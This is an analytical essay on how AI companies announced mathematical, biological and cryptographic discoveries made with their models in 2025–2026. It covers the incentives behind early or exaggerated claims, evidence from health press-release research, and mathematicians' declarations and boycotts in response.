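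The official reassurance is weaker evidence than the official warning. Governments want to prevent panic whether or not a danger is close, so they might well have offered the same reassurance anyway. One US official told Axios that "bank accounts are not being drained", which would also be true in the weeks before a serious attack. The US agencies consulted the companies when assessing the risk, so the two are not independent judges of it.

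The companies' own plans are more persuasive. They intend to replace the affected systems by mid-2027, and the critical ones earlier. They would be unlikely to allow that much time if they knew of an attack that took few resources and that anyone might soon repeat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, also reads the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent.

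Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the weaknesses are real and that a practical attack is not imminent. The agencies' confirmation is much weaker evidence about what the AI did. The companies wrote that their *researchers* found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", which could describe a model working alone or a specialist using one as an assistant. They did not disclose the cost, the number of failed attempts, or whether they had both found the same weakness. If they had, that would suggest a third laboratory could find it too.

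Withheld claims are also easier to believe when close to published work. In April, members of NIST's mailing list discussed a Google estimate of what a quantum attack on elliptic-curve signatures would require (*Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, 2026). Marcel Tiepelt found the figures unsurprising because other researchers had reached similar ones for RSA and given their details. Outsiders have no comparable paper to judge the December discoveries against.

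### Whether the companies should have withheld the details

The argument for withholding the methods is strong. Users can't replace the affected systems quickly, so publication would give every hostile government and criminal group time to exploit them. Secrecy also harms defenders less than usual, because RSA and elliptic curves both need replacing anyway, and an administrator who knew which one had failed would still move to the same post-quantum standards.

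However, the order of the work would change. A hospital or a power company has hundreds of systems and can't upgrade them all at once, and it can't work out where to start from advice to hurry everything. Soghoian fears that this would be like preparing for the year 2000 without the years of planning and testing, and that rushed upgrades would knock out important systems. Secrecy also keeps most academic cryptographers from checking whether the companies have judged the danger correctly. Soghoian understands that those who know the result have had to promise silence, and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

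Withholding the name of the affected encryption method also protects less than it seems to. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance tells operators to find and remove particular encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites. Valsorda drew his conclusion from that list, and a foreign intelligence service can do the same. If he is right, the people most able to misuse the name already have it, while many people who run ordinary systems do not. Operators may be rushing to replace the wrong method first if he is wrong. Either way, the case for withholding the name is much weaker than the case for withholding the details of the attack.

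The case for withholding the discovery dates is even weaker. The dates would help an attacker very little, and without them nobody can check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". The companies could have published a cryptographic fingerprint of their dated papers. This short code is calculated from a document, reveals nothing useful about its contents, and would not match any altered version. Once the papers came out, anyone could confirm that they were the originals. The joint statement includes no such fingerprint and sets no date for publishing the details, so this disclosure has no deadline, unlike an ordinary coordinated one.

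## Why companies announce early and claim too much

The December cryptography statement gave outsiders almost nothing to check. Most earlier announcements gave them more to check and had more specific faults. The table compares eleven cases.

| Announcement | Correct? | New? | Checkable on the day? | Fairly credited? | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab's 41 compounds, November 2023 | Doubtful | Critics found no new material | Partly, from the diffraction patterns | Not disputed | Critics reanalysed the data in 2024 |
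| o3's FrontierMath score, December 2024 | Probably, with undisclosed computing power | A record score | No | Many contributors did not know of OpenAI's role | Epoch apologised in January and published a lower score in April |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Yes | First to announce, by two days | The proofs, but not the test conditions | Not disputed | None needed |
| Ten Erdős problems, October 2025 | The proofs were | No | Yes, from published papers | No | Weil deleted the post |
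| Unit-distance disproof, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the experts' companion paper | None needed |
| HAWK attack, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by running the code | Not disputed | None needed |
| Ten results, August 2026 | Yes | Yes, but "no progress" for a decade was misleading | Yes, in Lean | Not in the sphere-packing chapter | OpenAI changed the sentence and revised the manuscript |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Yes | Yes, for the version with a force | Yes, after a press call | Disputed | Bubeck apologised for one remark |
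| ART enzyme system, September 2026 | The pattern is real, but its function is unknown | Unpublished, though other biologists knew of it | The DNA sequences, but not the function | Disputed | Anthropic edited its post after two weeks |
| 372 problems, October 2026 | Mostly | Apparently | 42% of the papers, in Lean | Unclear | OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 in four days |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 | Very probably | Yes, according to British officials | No | Outsiders cannot tell | None so far |

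Most of these cases were included because somebody complained, so they can't be used to estimate how often announcements go wrong. But the kind of fault has changed. Until 2025 the doubtful part was usually the headline claim, as with the A-Lab, o3 and the Erdős problems. Since May 2026 the headline theorems have held up, and the complaints have been about how companies described earlier work, whom they cited and how much they said people had contributed.

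Better models are one reason. Another is that a company that checks its proofs in Lean finds mistakes in them before anyone else does, though Lean doesn't catch faults in its references and press statements. The ART announcement had no comparable check, and critics questioned its main claim, much as they had with the A-Lab.

### Rivals and investors

Rivalry is the incentive with the most direct evidence, because Sam Altman has described it. OpenAI tried the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing about other people's success, and Live Science quotes him explaining why: "We were curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI announced its proof three days after finding it.

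OpenAI says it offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a joint announcement recognising their priority, so a wish to take all the credit doesn't fully explain what happened that week. OpenAI believed at the time that they had already won the race, so it wasn't giving up a chance to be first. But a company that cared only about headlines could have published without calling them.

Both companies are also selling shares or preparing to. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would go public in 2027 or sooner, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and wanted a clearer view of its finances. Its losses were widening, and Anthropic had just passed it in quarterly revenue for the first time. Anthropic listed first. Its *Amendment No.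 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The shares began trading two days later, and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

At these valuations, research results are very cheap advertising. Willison estimated that the whole Millennium search would cost $15 million at public prices. If the announcement raised OpenAI's valuation by 0.002%, or about $17 million, that would cover the cost. Nobody has measured whether the announcement had that effect, but The Next Web noted at the time that presenting the proof as evidence of rapid progress had commercial value for OpenAI, which was about to go public.

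Employees have money at stake too. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. According to Barchart, a financial news site, OpenAI planned to let its employees sell shares at the latest valuation. The people who write the posts therefore have a financial interest, though there is no evidence that any researcher exaggerated a result because of it.

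The listings can't be the whole explanation, because the FrontierMath, Olympiad and Erdős disputes all came before the companies filed. Friar described the listing as "another fundraise", and OpenAI had already raised $122 billion privately in March. A company that constantly needs capital has to impress investors whether or not it is going public. Going public may also make it more careful, since it becomes liable for what it tells investors. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), Friar called this a "credentializing moment", when outsiders start checking the balance sheet, but those checks will not cover the references in a mathematics manuscript.

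Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the dangers of AI so that Anthropic sounds like a normal company to investors. He says Anthropic also claims in it that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can take over the work of improving AI. If that is the business plan, a proof or an enzyme found by a model is valuable mainly as a sign that the plan is working. This gives the company a reason to exaggerate how independently the model worked, and Anthropic's announcement of ART understated what people had contributed.

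Mathematicians have complained about this use of their subject. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* says that companies publicise results "on market timelines", before the field has had time to evaluate them, and that there is a strong commercial incentive to overstate what products can do. Harris (2026), one of its drafters, adds in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the media repeat such claims uncritically. Mathematicians are not neutral, since AI threatens their standing and jobs, but the companies' financial position makes the charge plausible.

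### Recruits, governments and social media

The Leiden Declaration also acknowledges that companies have attracted mathematicians with well-paid jobs, computing power and interesting problems at a time when universities are short of money. An impressive result advertises all three. Jacob Tsimerman moved to OpenAI two months after checking its unit-distance proof, though nobody has shown that the result influenced his decision. A company also has to look responsible as well as successful if it wants to keep researchers who worry about the risks of AI. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September over those risks.

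Companies may also want governments to act on what they announce. OpenAI wrote on its Navier–Stokes page that it was important "to inform the world about the pace of AI progress", and that safety might require more deliberate choices about that pace. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying it will not slow down on its own and wants any limits to apply to the whole industry. Only governments can impose such limits on unwilling rivals, so a company with this position gains when officials believe AI is advancing quickly. A company that opposes regulation also gains from this belief, because it can argue that the country must not fall behind. The evidence for this motive is weaker than for the commercial one, because it shows what the companies want from governments but not that this affected how they described any particular result.

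Some exaggerated claims start with one person's social media post. Kevin Weil's false post about the Erdős problems restated a colleague's accurate one, and The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers echoed it. They could all repeat the news without opening any of the ten papers, and a vice-president can post such a claim without a mathematician reading it first. The person who posts gets attention immediately, while the company shares the embarrassment of a correction.

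### Haste, ignorance and the wish to warn

These incentives don't prove that anyone meant to mislead. People in a hurry make mistakes whether or not they are selling shares, and Buckmaster had to apologise for one of his own papers.

Companies also often claim too much because they do not know the existing literature. Specialists can miss a paper in their own field, as Guruswami and Gopalan missed one by Noga Alon, so a small team that releases ten results in several fields will probably miss some too.

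The wish to warn may be sincere. Someone who believes that a model marks a dangerous step has a good reason to tell people quickly, even before the references are in order, but not to leave out the success rate, the cost and the amount of human help. Omitting these details makes the announcement more impressive, but it also makes the warning less useful, because readers need them to judge how fast AI is advancing.

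Nearly all the errors in the disputed cases make the company look better. They make the result sound newer than it was, understate what people contributed, and leave out failures. Carelessness alone would sometimes lead companies to undersell their results, so this pattern suggests that incentives play a part. It doesn't prove it, because nobody disputes an announcement for being too modest. Incentives can also skew announcements without anyone being dishonest. A researcher who finds a surprising failure usually looks for the mistake, but may accept a surprising success after one reading.

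### A model of when to announce

A simple model, invented here for illustration, helps explain why the faults have moved from proofs to credit. Suppose a company has a result that is right with probability p, and being first with a correct result is worth V. If the company announces immediately and the result is wrong, it has to retract and loses c. If it waits and checks, it catches any error and avoids that loss, but with probability q a rival announces first and gets all of V.

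On average, announcing now is worth pV − (1 − p)c, and waiting is worth p(1 − q)V. Announcing now is better when

c < pqV / (1 − p)

If V = 100, p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56. Announcing now is worth 80 − 0.2c, which falls to 56 when c reaches 120. The company therefore prefers to check first only if its loss from a retraction would be greater than the entire prize.

The threshold rises quickly as the result becomes more certain, from 2,970 when p is 0.99 to 29,970 when p is 0.999, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. A company that is almost sure of its proof will almost never suffer the penalty, however large it is. The threat of embarrassment may still persuade the company to run Lean, but it gives the company no reason to delay once the proof has passed.

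Lean also shortens the wait. OpenAI formalised and checked the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, and a rival is unlikely to appear in that time. Searching the literature properly, or letting specialists read a 166-page manuscript, can take weeks, and q is much larger over weeks than over hours. A company in this position will check the proof in Lean and skip the slower checks. OpenAI came close to this in August, when it had Lean proofs of all ten results but gave specialists little time to read them.

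A penalty for poor scholarship, unlike one for false theorems, could make a company delay announcing a proof that is certainly right. Suppose announcing now carries a probability r of misstating the proof's novelty or leaving out someone's work, with a penalty of d, and waiting removes this risk. The company then waits if rd is greater than qV. With r = 0.5 and the same V and q as before, any d above 60 is enough to make it wait.

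Reducing q would also help. If every competitor agrees to publish on the same day, none of them loses by checking its results until then. The Olympiad's board apparently tried this in 2025, but OpenAI had not joined. Since q is only the company's estimate, a false rumour can cause as much haste as a true one.

The model overstates the loss from coming second, because a rival who publishes first rarely takes the whole prize. Mathematicians value a second proof by a different method, and OpenAI's blow-up result for the Euler equations without a force was still major after Buckmaster and Alpöge had published one with a force. If the second team to publish still gets half the prize, the threshold for c is also halved, though it still grows without limit as p approaches 1.

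### Why silence about failures does not give companies away

Economists have a reason to expect companies to disclose their failures voluntarily. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that buyers should read a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose companies' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each company can prove its own rate at no cost but cannot lie about it. If all companies stay silent, readers assume the average, 50%. Every company above 50% then does better by publishing. The silent ones now average 25%, so those above 25% publish too. This continues until readers can safely assume that a silent company has a success rate near zero.

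AI announcements don't meet most of the conditions this argument needs. A company cannot easily prove an internal model's success rate, because outsiders can't rerun the search or see whether some failures are missing from the list. A company that can choose the problems, the computing budget and the definition of success can also usually find a respectable rate to publish. OpenAI's own figures have pointed to rates as different as 45% and about 9%.

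Disclosure has drawbacks too. Rivals can learn from a list of failed problems where the hard ones are, and in cryptography the details might help attackers. Strong companies therefore sometimes have good reasons to stay silent, which lets weak ones do the same without revealing their weakness. Readers may also not know whether the company kept a count. Most of them see only a headline and never notice that a number is missing, so silence does little to hurt the company's reputation with the audience it most wants to impress.

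When a company doesn't say how often its model failed, a careful reader should still lower their estimate of its success rate a little. OpenAI gave no count of failures in August, and it was reasonable to suspect there had been many. It gave a count in October, when the success rate was impressive. This fits a weak version of the theory, in which companies disclose figures when the figures are good. But AGMAI had asked for the count a week earlier, so outside pressure may have mattered more.

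### Exaggeration in health press releases

Nobody seems to have measured exaggeration across a large sample of AI announcements, but researchers have measured it in university press releases. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. A claim counted as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article. For example, an article might report that wine drinkers get a certain disease more often, while the press release said that wine causes it.

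| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories exaggerated, if the release was | News stories exaggerated, if it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Human relevance claimed from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but much more was already in the press releases. Scientists usually help draft these releases and approve them, so Sumner and colleagues held the scientists mostly responsible, and blamed a culture of competition and self-promotion between universities. That culture existed even though universities don't sell shares, so commercial motives can't be the only cause of exaggeration in AI either.

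The exaggeration also brought no clear benefit. About 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims received some news coverage, compared with 50% of the others. The gap was about seven percentage points for the other two types of exaggeration, and none of the three differences was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a real advantage, because the data for causal claims were compatible with anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 22. It was also observational, so the exaggerated releases may have described less interesting research, which could have hidden a benefit from exaggerating.

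Later work by the same group found less exaggeration. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined press releases from journals and found unsupported advice in 23% and causal overstatement in 21%, according to figures cited in *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of press releases based on correlations overstated causation in 2014, and 13% in 2015, after the first study had attracted wide publicity. The uncertainty ranges for the two years overlap, and other things may have changed between them.

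A randomised trial tested whether more careful press releases lead to more careful news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, worked with nine British press offices, which sent them 312 press releases shortly before publication. They randomly assigned each release to receive a more accurate headline and main claim, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, both, or neither. In the last group, they only swapped one word for a synonym. Press offices could reject the suggestions. The team then collected 2,257 news stories and coded them without knowing which group each belonged to.

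News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had offered to correct the press release's claims, and 52% when they had not. The gain is small partly because many press releases in the comparison group were already accurate and press offices rejected some of the changes. When the team grouped press releases by whether their final claims matched the evidence, the figures were 60% and 32%. This second comparison is not randomised, and careful press officers may differ in other ways, so the true effect could be well below 28 points. In both randomised groups, 55% of press releases made the news, so correcting the claims had no visible effect on coverage.

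This last result applies even more strongly to AI companies than to universities. A university press officer may reasonably fear that a cautious release will get no coverage, but OpenAI and Anthropic can count on attention for almost anything they call a breakthrough. OpenAI would hardly have lost front-page coverage by mentioning the outside force in its first sentence about Navier–Stokes. If exaggeration helps such a company at all, it probably does so by impressing investors and recruits, an effect these studies did not measure.

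## Effects on trust and on policy

If exaggeration harms AI companies, it will do so by making researchers, the public and governments less likely to believe them. Mathematicians provide by far the most evidence, because they have written and signed their complaints.

### A declaration that took eight months

In September 2025, 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists spent a week at Leiden University discussing the mechanisation of mathematics. Sixteen of them, including Harris, then began drafting a declaration of principles, which they published on 2 June 2026. In Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden, describes "a long, arduous process" behind the 11-page text. The magazine opened its report with the unit-distance disproof, which OpenAI had announced 13 days earlier.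 The disproof may have brought in signatures, but it can't have prompted the declaration, because work on the text had begun eight months before.

The drafters believe that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to follow a proof. Jim Portegies, who led the project, complains that AI companies often keep key details private. His example is AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that solved three Olympiad problems in 2024. More than a year passed before its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

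The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* also makes recommendations to governments, including "Don't believe the hype". A minister who followed this advice would ask mathematicians with no stake in the company to check the claims in a press release before acting on them. Other recommendations include regulating the industry and funding mathematics independently, so that companies don't end up choosing which questions get studied.

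The advice fits the disputes of 2025 well, but an official who dismissed the theorems of 2026 as hype would have badly underestimated the technology. The warning still applies to what companies imply about cost, human help and general ability.

The International Mathematical Union, which represents mathematicians from all countries, endorsed the declaration the day it came out (Sorger, 2026, *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*). According to the Leiden Declaration's *News* page, *Nature* followed on 18 June, and mathematical societies in Mexico, Turkey and Norway have also supported it. The European Mathematical Society declined to endorse it. In its notice of 5 August on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, its executive committee called the text valuable but wanted more attention to the opportunities AI may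 create.

When OpenAI announced its ten results on 1 August, it expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effect on mathematics, including the declaration's signers. The same web page contained the "no progress" sentence that OpenAI later had to change.

### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

Twenty-five Fields medallists published their own statement on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof. Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the statement grew out of a week of discussions among them. He regrets that they had no time to consult as widely as the Leiden group did, but they thought the situation was too urgent to wait.

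The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to require a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years giving talks about the idea, discussing it and simplifying it until it was fit for a textbook. Solving problems was therefore a good proxy for the real goal, which the medallists call "conceptual understanding and insight". An AI system can now produce a solution without the years of human work before and after it. They warn that if companies pursue solutions anyway, the mass production of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground".

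The ground they have in mind is partly the training of students, whom supervisors often give problems in order to develop their skills. The best illustration comes from someone who refused to sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wanted to show that the difference between two successive cubes is never itself a cube, so he wrote out the differences, then the differences of those:

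| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 |
| First differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | |
| Second differences | 12 | 18 | 24 | | |
| Third differences | 6 | 6 | | | |

The last row is constant, and he found by experiment that this happens with any power. For nth powers, the nth differences all equal n!, which is 1 × 2 × … × n. This got him no closer to Fermat, but it helped him understand difference sequences far better when a teacher later explained them. A child who had asked a chatbot for the proof would have missed that.

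Gowers accepts that mathematics is in crisis but rejects the ranking of goals. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others mainly want understanding and value solving problems as a way to get it. He counts himself among the many who would in effect be told that their temperament is wrong. He also discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to some models and free use of its Pro models, but has never paid him.

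Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes a different objection to the argument in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that no individual can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups. Using a machine-checked proof that nobody understands would extend that habit. Nguyen is right about current practice. His comparison with satellite navigation, which made the old skill of finding longitude unnecessary, is weaker. Sailors used that skill only to learn where they were, while the medallists' central claim is that in mathematics people want the understanding itself.

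The other response in the post is from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, who agrees that understanding matters more than results but finds the complaint naive. For decades, universities have hired and promoted people by counting papers. Doğan argues that it would be strange to reward output for so long "and then blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it". Twenty-five of the most honoured people in the subject could have demanded a different system of rewards but didn't. This seems to me the most useful of the objections, because universities could act on it without any company's agreement.

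András Juhász of Oxford admits he fears for his own job. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand and explore the subject, rather than keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working. The medallists do not ask for problems to stay unsolved, but a company that met all their requests would presumably solve fewer.

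The medallists' prediction has had mixed support since the first big results. Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom quickly simplified and extended the non-sofic group proof, so at least one AI solution produced new understanding. But Thom told a reporter that the new concepts had come from people engaging with the proof, and that "it's not yet the AI that does it" (The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*). That fits the medallists' claim that an AI's ideas develop fully only if willing mathematicians take them up. Kun and Thom did this for one group in August, but it is much less certain that anyone will do it for all 372 problems that OpenAI released in October.

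### From signatures to changed behaviour

| | Leiden Declaration | Fields medallists' statement | Association for Human Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2 June 2026 | 11 September 2026 | 12 September 2026 |
| Preparation | Eight months | About a week | Under way before the Navier–Stokes news |
| What supporters agree to | Principles and recommendations | The statement | Not to work with AI companies or publish AI-written texts |
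| Supporters | More than 2,100 by 11 June; 4,440 at a later count | More than 7,200 by 16 September | 1,008 by 21 October |

The two texts that require only a signature have several times as many supporters as the association, which asks people to give something up. Signing doesn't imply a boycott. Bryna Kra, one of the Leiden organisers, went to a meeting of about 40 people at OpenAI's offices in August, and one signer said a chatbot had helped write her comment in support.

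Signers' comments on the Leiden Declaration give some direct evidence that a dispute changed people's minds. In the declaration's *Signatories*, Marcus Waurick of the TU Bergakademie Freiberg writes that the Navier–Stokes affair showed the declaration "is dearly needed". He was concerned less about the solution than about the discussion around it, which mixed research, personal interests and money. Most signers left no comment, so we can't tell how many agreed with him.

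Terence Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao looked back on "that infamous advertisement" with mixed feelings the day after the announcement. He wrote that companies were increasingly racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society". He still uses the tools and never doubted that the recent theorems were true, but he lost confidence in the companies' aims.

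The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) wants to protect mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies". Its pledge, set out on its *Members* page, rules out giving these companies technical labour, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity. Members can also join an "AI-free caucus" and promise not to use AI models in their research. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) reports that 654 of the 1,008 members had joined the caucus by 21 October. That is a real commitment by several hundred people, but some of them may never have used AI in their research and so had nothing to change.

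Mathematicians at Caltech wrote an open letter against an event at their university that OpenAI was sponsoring, and OpenAI then withdrew its sponsorship. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, a Chinese news article from 华尔街见闻, summarises the letter's complaint that companies announce that a model has solved something and leave mathematicians to verify, repair or sometimes refute the work, with no pay, credit or thanks. The sequence suggests that the letter caused the withdrawal, but the article includes no statement from OpenAI confirming this.

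Evidence that researchers avoid company tools for unpublished work is mostly anecdotal. The clearest case is that of the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who stopped using Claude after Anthropic announced an enzyme system his team had been studying. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of an article in *Science*, describes scientists who increasingly use chatbots to edit manuscripts and debug code, sometimes with years of unpublished work in the conversation. One concern is how much they can find out about how a company handles that work. Axios raises another, that the company supplying the tool can put far more resources into the same problem.

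People may distrust a company and still use its tools. Suppose, hypothetically, that a project takes 24 months, an AI tool would save two of them, and a leak to a rival would make the whole project worthless. Avoiding the tool is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is above 2/24, or about 8%. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% will keep using the tool, while trusting the company less than before. Moving to an account that the company doesn't train on would sacrifice even less time. Usage can therefore hold steady while trust falls, and counting the people who quit would leave out most of the damage.

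Secrecy between mathematicians may be a greater harm. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field" because anyone can paste a problem into a chatbot, add some encouragement and come back in an hour or two. Mathematicians have traditionally published such lists to attract help. Anderson's argument gives them a reason to stop, but it isn't evidence that they have stopped.

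Refusing to use AI tools is less risky for senior researchers than for junior ones. A Fields medallist's career will survive it, but a doctoral student has to compete for jobs with people who use AI every day. For this reason, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. They point out that most of the public debate had come from medallists, AI companies and established professors, although younger researchers had the most at stake.

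### What the public made of it

There is very little evidence of how the disputes affected public trust. The Washington Post reported in August that concern about AI was widening among lawmakers and the American public, but this concern was about white-collar jobs. The article gives no poll figures and does not connect the concern to any particular announcement. Some mathematicians quoted in it do make a connection, as a prediction. Drew Sutherland of MIT said that mathematicians might be "the canaries in the coal mine" for other professions.

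A general survey of trust in AI companies can't isolate the effect of one announcement, however large the sample. Suppose trust fell by five percentage points between August and October 2026. In those months people could have read about the Navier–Stokes proof, the quarrel over credit, threats to jobs and security incidents involving AI. The survey would not show which of these lowered trust, and many respondents would not have heard about the mathematics at all.

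An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would show one group an announcement as the company published it and another group the same text with the failures, the cost and the earlier work added. With about 1,600 people in each group, they would usually detect a difference of five percentage points. They would need to ask separately whether people believe the result and whether they trust the company, because most mathematicians in September believed the proof but were angry with OpenAI. The British trial of health press releases in 2019 had a similar design but measured what journalists wrote rather than what readers thought.

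### Which government actions can be traced to a result

Timing is poor evidence that the mathematical results influenced governments in 2026, because officials were responding to security incidents in the same months. A bill or speech about AI risk from that autumn is evidence of their influence only if its sponsor or speaker mentions them. Even then, a politician may be citing a famous proof to support a position held for years.

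When the National Security Agency called for faster encryption upgrades on 2 December, it referred to weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had discovered. The agency was responding to a mathematical result, since nobody has publicly reported an attack that used the weaknesses. Publicity did not prompt the call, because the companies told the government privately and announced the discoveries three days after the warning. It is less clear how much the result changed policy, as President Trump had already ordered a faster transition in June.

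People have claimed that the proofs influence policy more often than they have shown it. OpenAI says it wants to inform the world about the pace of progress, but this is only an aim, and an official would have to cite the Navier–Stokes proof to show an effect. The endorsements on the Leiden Declaration's news page come from mathematical societies, research institutes and a journal, with no government or parliament among them. The Fields medallists ask society to address the problem urgently, but they propose no law.

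Mathematicians have more control over their own institutions. Journals can refuse papers with missing citations and departments can stop counting publications without government action. The Association for Human Mathematics has working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies, and the Fields Institute in Toronto ran online panels from September to November on how to put the Leiden recommendations into practice. AGMAI, founded ten days after the medallists' statement, advises companies directly.

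## What these episodes do to the case for alignment research

People have drawn several lessons about AI safety from the disputed announcements, some of them conflicting. If a company exaggerated, AI may be less advanced than people feared, which makes alignment research look less urgent. But the research can also look more urgent, because a company that exaggerates may be less careful than people hoped.

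### How much an exaggeration costs the next claim

Outsiders judge the pace of AI progress partly from company announcements. When some of these prove false, the others become weaker evidence of rapid progress, and the case that alignment research is urgent loses support.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 occasions to announce a major result, and each really has the result on the same 100. Both announce all 100. The careful company also announces 5% of the 900 results it doesn't have, which adds 45 false claims. Of its 145 announcements, 100 are true, so its next one has a 69% chance of being true. The careless company announces 30% of the results it doesn't have, which adds 270 false claims. Only 100 of its 370 announcements are true, so its next one has a 27% chance of being true, even though both companies have made the same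 discoveries.

A public machine-checked proof makes a company's claim more credible, because a false claim would also have to pass Lean's check. Suppose every true result comes with such a proof and outsiders compare the formal statement with the original problem, but a mistranslation or a bug still lets through one false claim in a hundred. The careful company's 45 false claims then fall to about half a claim on average, and the careless company's 270 to about three. Their credibility rises to 99.6% and 97.4% respectively, so a reader can believe either company's theorem without trusting the company.

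Lean can confirm that a model proved a theorem, but it can't check an announcement's other claims, such as how often the model fails or whether it is equally good at running a laboratory. The 69% and 27% figures still apply to those claims. OpenAI's October release contains both kinds of claim. An outsider has repeated the check of the zeta-function proof, as Leech and colleagues note, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the count of about 4,000 attempts.

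The main objection to this first argument is that the case for urgency never depended much on the discredited claims. When critics refute a claim, readers should return to their earlier view, not conclude that AI is standing still. AI systems also soon matched the exaggerated claims made about mathematics in 2024 and 2025. Epoch measured a FrontierMath score above 25% about ten months after OpenAI reported one, and two amateurs used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve an open Erdős problem less than three months after Kevin Weil's false post. A reader who had believed both claims would have been wrong about the pace of progress by less than a year. This defense doesn't extend to the A-Lab's new materials, which critics think never existed.

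Evidence of the pace of AI development also comes from sources other than announcements of discoveries. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This figure, too, is self-reported. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

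Urgency is also only part of the case for alignment research. A model that turns out to be weaker than its maker claimed is not more reliable as a result.

### A forecast that mathematics changed

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real result as hype and fail to prepare for what comes next. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

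Progress in mathematics was a major reason. Models became good at it, he argues, because they can combine persistence with ideas from many neighbouring fields, and because a computer can check whether they have succeeded. AI research has a similar check, since researchers can measure whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting unseen text. Patel thinks AI companies will benefit from this more than mathematicians have. Mathematicians want to understand a result, and two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement James Maynard of Oxford told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from the proof. A company can use a new training method the next day, even if nobody understands why it works.

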